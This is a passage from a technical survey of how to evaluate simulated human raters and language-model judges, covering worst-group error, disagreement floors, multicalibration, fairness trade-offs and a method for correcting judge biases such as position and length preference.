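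The fourth benchmark, CivilComments, is the closest to the ratings discussed here, since it labels online comments as toxic or not. Balancing reached 71.8% on it and group DRO 69.9%, a difference within the margin of error. MultiNLI was the exception, with 68.9% for balancing and 78.0% for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing throws away too much data when only a small part of the data contains the misleading feature.

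Their most relevant result is about choosing between models. When they chose training settings by average accuracy on the validation data instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy on new data fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. This is fairly direct evidence against selecting models by average fit, at least where a misleading feature gives the right answer for most of the data.

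Balancing can also fail. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balanced the data only by answer, which requires no group labels. When they did this by showing the model examples with rare answers more often, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training on the two most unbalanced datasets. They think the model memorized the few examples in the smallest group.

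*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) presents a method that takes less computation because it retrains only the final layer of the network, using new data with equal group sizes. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the method improved accuracy on the worst group only when the new data were better balanced than the original data, so the improvement seems to come mostly from the balance. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that the retrained models remain susceptible to misleading features.

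All of these methods need some group labels or a good substitute. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that such labels are rarely available. They also found that choosing a model by its worst-group performance becomes unreliable when the validation data contain very few examples from the small groups.

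### When the worst group is just the most divided one

A model that classifies photos of birds can in principle reach 100% accuracy in every group, because each photo has a right answer. When a model predicts ratings, disagreement among the raters sets a minimum error. In a group that splits 50-50, no model can get above 50% accuracy or below a Brier score of 0.25.

This is a serious problem for the maximum over groups. For example, if one group splits 50-50 and the simulated rater predicts 0.5, the prediction is perfect. In a second group, 10% say "harmful" and the model predicts 0.4, four times too high. The Brier score is 0.25 in the first group and 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 in the second, so the worst-group error comes from the group that the model simulates perfectly.

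Real data raise the same ambiguity. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that on one dataset, a language model's labels disagreed with 38% of the individual labels from Black evaluators, compared with 23% to 30% for other ethnic groups. This could mean that the model misjudges what Black evaluators think. It could also mean that Black evaluators disagreed more with each other, and the raw error rate can't tell us which. (None of the 21 tests for group differences in error remained significant after correction for the number of tests, so chance is a third possibility.)

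The natural reply is to subtract each group's disagreement floor before taking the maximum:

worst-group excess error = the maximum of (R_g − floor_g) over all groups g on the list.

In the invented case above, the excess error is 0 in the first group and 0.09 in the second, so the maximum is now correctly in the second group. The ranking by cell stays the same for F, O and C, because the floor is 0.21 in every cell.

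Average fit doesn't have this problem when one compares models on the same ratings. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) points out that subtracting the floors from an average lowers every model's score by the same amount. But subtracting them before taking a maximum can change which group is the worst, and therefore which model scores best.

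Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example. In group 1 every rating is 0.1. In group 2 half the ratings are 0 and half are 1, so the mean is 0.5. Each of the two candidate models predicts a single number for everyone.

| Prediction | Squared error in group 1 | Squared error in group 2 | Excess in group 1 | Excess in group 2 |
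|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The raw maximum favors 0.6, since 0.26 is less than 0.29. But that choice makes a large error in group 1 to gain almost nothing in group 2, where most of the error is unavoidable. The excess error favors 0.3. (Agarwal and Zhang measure excess against the better of the two available models instead of the best possible prediction, which changes the numbers but not the winner.)

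They also give a case where choosing the model with the lowest worst-group excess error seems to be a mistake. Model X has errors of 0.5 in group 1 and 0.9 in group 2, and model Y has errors of 0.51 and 0.4. The lowest achievable errors are 0 and 0.4, so the worst excess is 0.5 for X and 0.51 for Y. X is therefore chosen, even though Y is far better in group 2 and almost as good in group 1. This happens partly because the maximum ignores every group but one. Publishing the errors of all the groups alongside the maximum would reveal such cases.

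Raw error still matters for some uses, such as when a simulated rater makes decisions on behalf of individuals. A person in an evenly divided group gets the wrong prediction half the time, even though no model could do better. Excess error is the better guide to whether the model is at fault.

### Estimating the floor from repeated ratings

Computing excess error requires each group's floor, which for the Brier score is easy to get from repeated ratings. If a share p of a group calls an item harmful, the floor for that item is p(1 − p), and two members drawn at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The group's floor is therefore half the rate at which pairs of its raters disagree about the same item, averaged over items. Pairs in the North-older cell disagree 42% of the time, which gives the floor of 0.21.

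This estimate is right on average even with two raters per item. Inserting the observed share directly into p(1 − p) gives a floor that is too low, on average by a quarter when each item has four raters.

For accuracy, the bias is harder to avoid. Suppose a group is evenly split and three of its members rate each item. At least two of the three always agree, and the observed majority averages 75%, so the error floor appears to be 0.25 when it is really 0.5. A perfect simulated rater would seem to have large excess error. This is a good reason to prefer the Brier score for this purpose.

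Even for the Brier score, two raters from the same group have to rate the same item. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, items often did not have two Black annotators or two Asian annotators.

Another way is to train the best possible predictor for each group and use its error as the floor. Konti and colleagues do this for groups of patients who have had different medical tests. They hold out part of a group's data, use the rest to choose and train a model, and measure its error on the held-out part. They repeat this until every part has been held out, then average the errors. Choosing a model and measuring its error on the same patients would make the floor look too low.

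The trained predictor may also be worse than the best possible one, which makes the floor too high and hides real errors. Konti and colleagues therefore subtracted a margin for uncertainty from the floor, with a larger margin for smaller groups. This is sensible in training because it keeps the method from neglecting small groups, but in a test it would make them look worse than they are. An error in the floor that is the same for every group doesn't change which group has the largest excess. Oren and colleagues relied on this when they subtracted a floor for each topic, estimated with a very simple language model. Without that step, their robust training focused almost entirely on topics that are hard to predict, such as long news stories.

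The hardest question is whose disagreement should count as unavoidable. Among northerners, 38% call the response harmful, so random pairs of northerners give a floor of 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.2356. F's Brier score equals the floor calculated this way in the North, in the South, among younger people and among older people. By this measure, F has no excess error in any of the four groups, even though it can't distinguish one person from another. Pairing only northerners in the same age band lowers the floor to 0.21, which gives F an excess error of 0.0256.

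Konti and colleagues prove more generally that recording more about the same people never raises the best achievable error. A floor computed from coarse groups therefore counts differences between subgroups as ordinary disagreement. Anyone who reports an excess error should also state which facts about the raters the floor accounts for.

### Robust methods without group labels

Often nobody knows which groups matter, or the data contain no information about the raters. Some robust methods then use the error on the hardest cases instead of the error on the worst group. The best-known measure is the conditional value at risk, the average error over the fraction α of cases with the highest error.

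If every group on a list has at least a share α of the cases, this measure is never lower than the worst-group error. A group with exactly that share is one possible selection of that fraction of the cases, and the measure is computed on the hardest selection. A larger group's average error can't exceed that of its own hardest cases, so the bound holds for it too. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses this as the theoretical case for such methods, since lowering the measure guarantees a low error for every large enough group, including groups that nobody thought of.

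The main objection is that the hardest cases may just be noise. This is a very strong objection for ratings, as the running example shows. The smallest cells hold 10% of the raters, so α is set to 0.1 here. The hardest 10% of cases for C are raters who disagree with the majority in their cell, and C's squared error on each is 0.7² = 0.49. For F, the hardest cases are raters who say "harmful", each with a squared error of 0.62², or about 0.38. So F scores better than C, even though C's predictions are exactly right. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone scores better than both, because its squared error is 0.25 in every case. Without group labels, the measure penalizes a model for being confident about a majority whenever a minority exists.

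Experiments on real data show similar problems. Zhai and colleagues trained models on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and tested them on groups defined by race and sex. Two robust methods that don't use group labels did worse than ordinary training both on average and in the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training cases, and the robust methods became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, the robust methods deteriorated badly, while ordinary training got only slightly worse.

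One approach is to discard a small fraction of the highest-error cases at each training step and apply the robust method to the rest. This makes sense if those cases are mistakes. But a simulated rater that fits the majority makes its largest errors on people who disagree with it, so discarding those cases could remove the people a worst-group test is meant to protect.

Oren and colleagues worried that the hardest sentences in a collection of text would include ungrammatical ones, so they had an algorithm sort the sentences into topics and trained for the worst mix of topics rather than the hardest sentences. A researcher could sort items in the same way without knowing anything about the raters, but this would miss groups of people who rate the same items differently. Idrissi and colleagues found that methods that train without group labels still needed them in the validation data, because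 the methods' worst-group accuracy also fell sharply when the model was chosen by average accuracy.

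## Multicalibration

Multicalibration tests whether a simulated rater's errors lean in one direction, whereas worst-group error measures their size. Multicalibration requires the errors to average out to zero within every listed group, at every level of the prediction. If a model gives some older northerners a 70% chance of saying "harmful", about 70% of them should say it.

Multicalibration comes from research on algorithmic fairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender whose model gives the same low score to everyone in a poor community, including the people who would repay. If the score equals the community's average repayment rate, the model is perfectly calibrated for that community, even though it scores the reliable borrowers too low.

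### Three conditions

Let x be a rater-item pair, f(x) the predicted probability that the rater labels the item "harmful", and y the actual rating (1 for "harmful", 0 otherwise). The residual is y − f(x). E[A | B] is the average of A over the pairs that satisfy B.

- Calibration: E[y − f(x) | f(x) = v] = 0 for every predicted value v.
- Multiaccuracy: E[y − f(x) | x in g] = 0 for every listed group g.
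- Multicalibration: E[y − f(x) | f(x) = v and x in g] = 0 for every v and every g.

Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy. It also implies ordinary calibration if "everyone" is one of the groups on the list.

No real model meets these conditions exactly, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow a tolerance α. In each group, the average at each predicted value may be off by up to α. A fraction α of the group's members are exempt, because some predicted values occur too rarely to check. They also compare predictions with each person's true probability of a "yes" instead of the actual answer, which makes little difference in large groups.

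Multiaccuracy is much weaker than multicalibration. Suppose a simulated rater gives a single answer for each person instead of a probability, and answers "harmful" for a random 30% of younger northerners. The true rate is also 30%, so it is multiaccurate in that cell. But only 30% of the people for whom it answers "harmful" agree. Its Brier score is 0.42, twice the disagreement floor of 0.21.

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, prove that multicalibration rules out this kind of overconfidence and multiaccuracy doesn't. They also propose conditions in between. The simplest adds one requirement to multiaccuracy:

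E[f(x)(y − f(x)) | x in g] = 0 for every listed group g.

A model that satisfies the condition can't vary its predictions within a group more than the true probabilities vary. All younger northerners have a true probability of 0.3, so the model would have to predict 0.3 for all of them. The model that gives single answers fails because the left-hand side is 0.09 − 0.3 = −0.21.

### Groups that a simple rule can pick out

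The list can't include every possible set of pairs. If it did, it would include the pairs rated "harmful", whose average rating is 1, and only a model that predicts every rating correctly would pass. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) note in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict the list to groups that a computation of limited size can identify from the information the model has. The computation might be a rule that combines up to four attributes, for example, or a small decision tree. They imagine an auditor who looks at the results afterwards and finds a set of people for whom the predictions were too low. The developers may have missed something in the data, or these people may just have happened to turn out that way. If a simple rule picks out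 the set, the developers could have found it, and the model should have been right about it. Otherwise, the auditor has no good case against them.

For simulated raters, x is a pair of rater and item, so the rule can use facts about either or both. For example, a group could be older raters judging medical answers. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) says the benefit for automated evaluation is that a multicalibrated model can't systematically overrate or underrate texts by certain authors, texts that certain judges prefer, or texts with certain linguistic features.

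Five yes-or-no facts about the rater and five about the item give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, because a rule can require, exclude or ignore each fact. Checking that many groups one by one is still feasible, but each added fact triples the number, so it soon stops being feasible. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the task is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance when no rule fits the data perfectly. Kearns and colleagues prove the same for checking related fairness conditions. No fast method is likely to work in every case, but they argue that ordinary learning algorithms often find violations in practice.

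### Errors that cancel

F predicts 0.38 for everyone, which equals the true rate overall, in each region and in each age band. F is therefore exactly calibrated overall and multicalibrated on these four groups, although its prediction is off by 0.32 for both older northerners and younger southerners.

This table shows the largest average residual, ignoring its sign, at any predicted value in any group on the list.

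| Groups on the list | F | O | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| North, South, younger, older | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The four cells | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0 |

O fails even ordinary calibration, which doesn't use groups, because it predicts 0.05 for people who say "harmful" 30% of the time and 0.95 for people who say it 70% of the time. F's errors show up only when the list of groups includes combinations of region and age.

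Kearns and colleagues give a similar example, with race and gender evenly split and independent of each other. A classifier accepts all black men and white women and rejects all black women and white men. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so it looks fair on either attribute alone. They call this "fairness gerrymandering". The errors cancel in the same way as F's, although their classifier distinguishes between the combinations and F fails to distinguish between combinations that differ.

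Real data rarely cancel this neatly. In Occhipinti and colleagues' offensiveness ratings, the difference between Black women and all raters was close to the sum of the differences for Black raters and for women. If both the group differences and the model's predictions add up like this, getting the single attributes right is enough. But confirming that they add up requires checking some combinations, and Kearns and colleagues found that standard learning methods produced violations on combined groups in real data.

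### How much a small group counts

Papers on multicalibration disagree about how to weight groups of different sizes, and the choice can decide whether a model passes.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues average the residual within each group above a stated minimum size, without weighting by group size. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) also analyzes a measure that divides by group size. Gopalan and colleagues average over the whole population, which multiplies the group's average residual by the group's share of the population. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) does this too, and adds up the errors over all predicted values. Averaging over the population gives small groups little effect on the measure, as in average fit.

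*Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) takes an intermediate approach, dividing each group's error by the noise expected if the model were perfectly calibrated. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so a group's weight grows roughly with the square root of its size. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) limits each group's share multiplied by its squared error, which weights groups in much the same way.

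For F, the three weightings give these errors:

| Weighting | North-younger (40% of raters, off by 0.08) | North-older (10% of raters, off by 0.32) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Square root of the share | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Share | 0.032 | 0.032 |

If the weight is the share, the two cells look equally good, and F passes on all four cells at a tolerance of 0.05.

One reason to give small groups less weight is that their averages are noisy. Guy and colleagues found that without the adjustment for noise, the largest error over many groups was mostly noise, and *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) also holds that the guarantee should weaken for rarer groups. But Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that weighting by share leaves a loophole. A model could spread its predictions over many slightly different values, each assigned to very few people, so that each error counted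 for almost nothing.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) defines multicalibration with an adjustable scale that covers several of these versions. It also separates the size of the miscalibration from the strength of the evidence for it, which a single weighted number combines. For example, an error of 0.05 can be 20 standard deviations from zero in one dataset and 2 in another.

For simulated raters, weighting each group's error by its share of the data can hide large errors in small groups, which group tests are supposed to reveal. It seems better to report each group's unweighted residual with its standard error, so that readers can see both the size of the error and how noisy the estimate is.

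### Correcting a model step by step

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that turns any model into a multicalibrated one. In a simplified form, it works like this:

1. Round the predictions to a fixed grid.
2. For every group and every predicted value, compute the average residual of the pairs in that group with that prediction.
3. If all of these averages are within the tolerance, stop.
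4. Otherwise, choose one that isn't, add it to the predictions for those pairs, cut off anything below 0 or above 1, and return to step 1.

The loop is necessary because groups overlap. Correcting the predictions for older people also changes them for some northerners.

Each correction lowers the Brier score. Suppose the chosen pairs make up a share s of the population and their average residual is Δ. After adding Δ to their predictions, their average squared error is

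E[(y − f − Δ)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2Δ E[y − f] + Δ² = E[(y − f)²] − Δ²,

because E[y − f] is Δ for these pairs. The overall Brier score therefore falls by sΔ². Cutting off impossible values can only help, and Detommaso and colleagues' version of the proof allows for the small losses from rounding.

This is also why the algorithm stops. The Brier score starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so there is room for only so many corrections of a given size. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1, the grid has steps of 0.1, and every group has at least 10% of the pairs. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues skip any predicted value held by less than 1% of a group (the tolerance times the grid step), so each correction affects at least 0.1% of all pairs. It then lowers the score by at least 0.001 × 0.1² = 0.00001, and there can be at most 100,000 corrections. (Their own bound has a larger constant, to allow for estimating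 the averages from samples.)

It usually takes far fewer. The table shows how F changes when the list contains the four cells and the algorithm always makes the correction that lowers the Brier score most, as in Detommaso and colleagues' version.

| Correction | Average residual | New prediction | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.38 for everyone | 0.2356 |
| North-older | +0.32 | 0.70 | 0.2254 |
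| South-younger | +0.32 | 0.70 | 0.2151 |
| North-younger | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.2126 |
| South-older | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.2100 |

After four corrections, F has become C. If the list contains only the North, the South, younger people and older people, the algorithm makes no corrections, because all the averages are zero from the start.

However, adding a single combination to that short list is enough to fix F. If the predictions are right on average for all northerners and for older northerners, then by subtraction they must also be right on average for younger northerners. The same argument applies to older and younger southerners. With more attributes, or attributes with more than two values, one combination no longer determines the rest.

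Two corrections turn O into C without using any groups: adding 0.25 to every prediction of 0.05 and subtracting 0.25 from every prediction of 0.95.

On real data, the averages come from samples, so the algorithm can fit noise. Detommaso and colleagues attribute part of this overfitting to combinations of group and predicted value that contain only a few ratings. They reduce it by correcting all predictions above or below some value, instead of only those equal to that value. Reusing the same ratings can also give misleading averages, because the sets to check depend on the corrections already made. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much the algorithm can learn about any single rating.

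With MCGrad, a more practical method, users name the relevant features but don't have to list groups. The method trains decision trees on those features and the model's current prediction, adds the trees' corrections to the prediction, and repeats until the error on held-out data stops falling. If the first round increases that error, the model is left unchanged. Tax and colleagues report that Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of its models. Among more than 120 of these, it reduced a standard measure of calibration error for 86% and log loss (a measure of accuracy similar to the Brier score) for 89%.

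### Checking is easier than repairing

Someone who only wants to know whether a simulated rater is good enough can compute the averages in step 2 and leave the predictions alone. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, write the check as the largest absolute value of

E[c(x) · w(f(x)) · (y − f(x))],

where c picks out a group and w picks out a range of predictions. Setting c to 1 gives ordinary calibration, and setting w to 1 gives multiaccuracy. The formula involves only predictions, ratings and group membership, so anyone can apply it to a commercial model without seeing how it works inside. Futami and Ishida also show how to estimate it from incomplete labels. For example, a platform that knows which posts some users have flagged, but not which posts others looked at and found acceptable, could combine the flagged cases with unlabeled ones,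 provided it knows the overall share of "harmful" judgments.

To repair a model, the developer also needs to know the group of every future rater it simulates, not just of those in the validation sample, because the corrections usually depend on the rater's group. Group labels aren't always necessary, though. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, improved accuracy for groups such as Black women without giving their algorithm race or gender, because it can use other features related to those attributes. The developer also needs new human ratings to check the repaired model, since it has been fitted to the old ones.

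When a repaired model passes the test, we may learn little about the language model it started from. F contains no information about differences between people, yet four corrections turned it into the best possible predictor for this example. All of that improvement came from the human ratings. A fair test would compare the repaired model with a table of group averages computed from the same ratings. This comparison is worth making because none of Chen and colleagues' language models beat such a table.

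### Five-point scales

Many ratings are scores from 1 to 5. The simplest way to extend multicalibration to them is to rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and let f(x) predict the mean. The formulas stay the same, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the criterion for any outcome between 0 and 1.

But a model can predict every group's mean correctly and still miss how the members of a group disagree. Four men rated the Reddit comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups have a mean of 2.5, but the women's ratings are more spread out.

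A better option is to turn the scale into four yes-or-no questions: is the rating at least 2, is it at least 3, is it at least 4, and is it 5? *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) checks calibration for five ordered categories in this way. For that comment, the true shares are 100%, 50%, 0% and 0% for the men and 50%, 50%, 25% and 25% for the women, so the difference is visible. Each question can then have its own multicalibration test. Repairing the four predictions separately can produce impossible results, such as a higher probability of "at least 4" than of "at least 3", so they need a final adjustment to ensure that the probability never rises from one threshold to the next.

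The strictest version requires calibration for the whole distribution of ratings. Among all pairs in a group with the same five predicted probabilities, the actual ratings must occur in those proportions. If probabilities come in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible predictions for a yes-or-no question but 1,001 for a five-point scale, and most of the 1,001 would have hardly any ratings. Gopalan and colleagues show that the number of ratings needed grows exponentially with the number of categories, and they consider full multicalibration practically infeasible for more than a few categories. Their weaker conditions avoid this growth.

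Calibrating only the most common rating is unreliable. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) notes that approximate calibration is unstable for discrete properties like this one. A tiny change in the probabilities can switch the most common rating from 2 to 3.

A model might also need to predict how much a group disagrees, for example as the variance of its ratings. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be impossible to multicalibrate predictions of the variance alone. Suppose everyone gives one comment a 1 and another comment a 2. Each comment has zero variance, so a correct model predicts zero for both. But if "all comments" is also on the list, the test pools the two comments because their predictions match, and the pooled ratings have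 a variance of 1/4. No prediction of the variance alone can pass for each comment and for both together. If the model also predicts the mean, the two comments have different predictions and the test no longer pools them. Calibrating both the mean and the variance takes more ratings than calibrating the mean alone.

### Where the two criteria part

O ties with C on worst-group accuracy, but its probabilities are off by 0.25 everywhere. F is multicalibrated on region and age separately, but it is right for only 30% of raters in two of the four cells. So a model can do well on either criterion and badly on the other.

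Listing the right combinations would expose F. But even perfect multicalibration on every cell doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because no model can be accurate on an evenly divided cell.

Fairness researchers often ask for a different property, equal error rates, which requires that the false positive rate and the false negative rate each be the same in every group. The false positive rate is how often the model predicts "harmful" for people who did not say it, and the false negative rate is how often the model fails to predict "harmful" for people who did.

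C fails this test as badly as possible, even though it is exactly right about every cell. It never predicts "harmful" for younger northerners, so its false positive rate there is 0% and its false negative rate is 100%. It always predicts "harmful" for older northerners, so the rates are reversed. F never predicts "harmful", so it has the same error rates in all four cells and passes.

This isn't a quirk of the example. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration within groups conflicts with a version of equal error rates that uses the predicted probabilities directly. Let a be the average prediction for people who did not say "harmful", and b the average for people who did, and require a and b to be the same in every group. In a calibrated group where a share p say "harmful", the average prediction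 must equal p:

(1 − p)a + pb = p, or equivalently a = p(1 + a − b).

If two groups have different values of p, this can hold for both only if 1 + a − b is zero, which makes a = 0 and b = 1, so the model predicts every individual perfectly. It can therefore hold for both groups only if they have the same base rate or the model is never wrong. In the running example, the North and the South both have a base rate of 38%, and C's error rates are the same in the two regions.

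The best-known real case is COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Defenders replied that the scores were calibrated for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, using an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

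false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate).

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of "yes" predictions that are correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and the false negative rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

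Using different cutoffs for different groups can bring their error rates closer together, but a "yes" may then be correct less often in one group than in another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a cutoff of 0.5 for both, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.3 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and makes the false negative rates nearly equal too. By Chouldechova's equation, though, a "yes" is then correct only about 54% of the time in the second group, compared with about 73% in the first. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that it is possible to keep calibration and equalize a single error rate, but that no method of doing so beats replacing some of the model's predictions with random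 ones.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates needn't be a sign of unfairness. Suppose a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city 20%, and is right about both. The wetter city's mayor could complain that its sunny days got much higher forecasts of rain than the other city's, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that making predictions worse can sometimes lower a group's false positive rate, so a lower rate doesn't always benefit the group.

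Some researchers defend equal error rates as a way to correct for past discrimination, for instance when a group's low repayment rate reflects unfairly low wages. This argument is weaker for simulated raters, which are meant to reproduce each group's actual views.

Worst-group error and multicalibration don't conflict in this way, because a limit on the largest error doesn't require errors to be equal across groups. A model that predicts the true probability for every combination of the listed attributes is multicalibrated on all groups defined by those attributes. No model that uses only these attributes has a lower Brier score in any of those groups.

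## Multicalibration tried on language-model judges

Researchers have mostly used multicalibration on language models to correct confidence scores, not to decide whether a simulated rater is good enough. But their experiments also show how badly calibrated the models are within groups before correction, and how much of the error a simpler method would remove.

In early work, Detommaso and colleagues predicted whether a language model's answer to a question was correct. Questions don't come with ready-made groups, so the researchers created them by clustering the questions by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and by asking a language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt had to do with mathematics. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, multicalibrating on the clusters improved the Brier score from 0.305 to 0.225, averaged over four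 language models. However, a correction that ignored the groups reached 0.228, so the groups added very little. The original algorithm, which had no safeguards against overfitting, reached only 0.252.

### Judge biases as errors within groups

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to predictions of human preferences. The judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and gives its confidence that a person would prefer the first. Earlier research found that such judges tend to favor answers in a particular position, longer answers, and answers written by models from their own family.

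The paper treats each bias as miscalibration within a group of comparisons, such as all those in which the first answer is longer. If the judge is 80% confident in the first answer for some of these, but people choose it only 65% of the time, the judge overrates longer answers there. The bias in a group is the largest gap, in any band of confidence such as 70% to 80%, between the judge's average confidence in the first answer and how often people choose it.

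Grouping comparisons by position takes some care because every comparison has a first answer. The researchers split comparisons into two groups, according to whether the judge first saw the answer from the model whose name comes first alphabetically. A judge that always favors the first answer by the same amount makes the same error in both groups, so one correction for the whole dataset could remove this bias.

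### How CaLLM corrects the judge

The correction method, called CaLLM, works as follows:

1. The judge, Meta's open-weight model Muse-Glimmer-30B, states its confidence in the first answer.
2. The same model produces an embedding of each answer, and CaLLM subtracts one from the other. Whatever the answers have in common largely cancels, which leaves differences such as length.
3. A standard compression technique reduces the result to between 4 and 32 numbers.
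4. MCGrad, the tree-based method described in the last section, takes these numbers, the judge's confidence and people's actual choices. It searches for sets of comparisons where the confidence is wrong and corrects them.

Nobody tells MCGrad which answers are longer or which model wrote them. The researchers also tested a version that does receive this information.

They used five datasets. Each time, they fitted the correction on four-fifths of the comparisons and tested it on the rest, keeping comparisons with the same prompt in the same part.

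| Dataset | Comparisons | What the judge has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | Which answer to a safety-related prompt annotators found more helpful |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | Which answer users preferred for their own prompts |
| PPE | 10,200 | The same, with prompts in several languages |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | Which answer is correct, as verified by hand |
| MT-Bench | 709 | Which answer most of the human experts preferred |

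They discarded ties, including MT-Bench comparisons on which the experts split evenly. This makes the data cleaner than the ratings discussed earlier, where disagreement between people is often the main difficulty.

The paper compares CaLLM with the raw judge and four existing methods. BPC asks the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and averages the results. PORTIA interleaves the two answers so that neither comes first. CalibraEval also swaps the order and learns a mapping that removes the preference for one position. LenControl estimates how the judge's preference depends on answer length, then predicts the preference for answers of equal length. CaLLM has a considerable advantage over these four methods because only CaLLM fits its correction to human choices.

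### What the correction achieved

The researchers measure errors in units of noise, as Guy and colleagues do. A group's error is the largest total difference between the judge's predictions and people's choices over any range of confidence. The result for each bias is the worst group's error. The paper also converts this result into a percentage relative to prevalence, so an error of 10% is not a gap of 10 percentage points.

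The 14 tests covered three biases on five datasets, leaving out family bias on PKU, which contains no answers from the judge's own family. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of them. Compared with the raw judge, it reduced error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family. The best medians among the other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%.

This table gives the errors for length, in percent. Platt scaling, a standard method that fits one correction curve to the whole dataset, uses human choices but no groups.

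| Dataset | Raw judge | Best of the four existing methods | Platt scaling | CaLLM | CaLLM with groups named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 22.5 | 19.2 | 18.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| ArenaExpl | 16.2 | 10.1 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE | 16.1 | 10.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench | 13.1 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench | 16.2 | 14.6 | 18.5 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

CaLLM also had the lowest error on all five datasets for combinations of the three biases. On RewardBench, BPC had the lowest error for position alone, at 6.1%, but when the test included combinations, its error rose to 11.7%, compared with 7.3% for CaLLM. With an older and smaller judge, Qwen 2.5-7B, CaLLM had the lowest error in 10 of 12 tests. CaLLM worked with embeddings from a small separate model too, though less well for length, so it doesn't require access to the judge's internals.

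The paper's main result is that CaLLM left no significant miscalibration in 12 of the 14 tests, but the raw judge had already passed five of them. The pass mark is generous. A judge fails only if its error exceeds 4.71 units of noise, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.00001, and a noise unit is larger when there is less data. CaLLM would fail on PKU with an error of about 3.4%, but could pass on MT-Bench with an error of about 28%. It failed only for length on PKU and ArenaExpl, the two largest datasets, with errors of about 5%, and passed every MT-Bench test even though its errors there were all above 11%.

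These MT-Bench errors may be mostly noise. Tax and colleagues note that even a perfectly calibrated model scores about 1.6 noise units on average, which would be nearly 10% here. But the dataset is too small to tell whether the judge is good.

Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, and log loss fell by 24%. The paper proves that accuracy must rise if the corrected judge is calibrated on the decisions it reverses. For example, suppose it reverses 10% of the original decisions and is 70% confident in each new choice. The new choices are then right 70% of the time and the old ones 30%, so accuracy rises by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 4 percentage points. If calibration is only approximate, the guaranteed gain shrinks by an amount that depends on how much calibration error is allowed. The proof requires the groups to include those defined by the judge's original decisions. MCGrad approximates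 this by using the judge's original confidence as an input.

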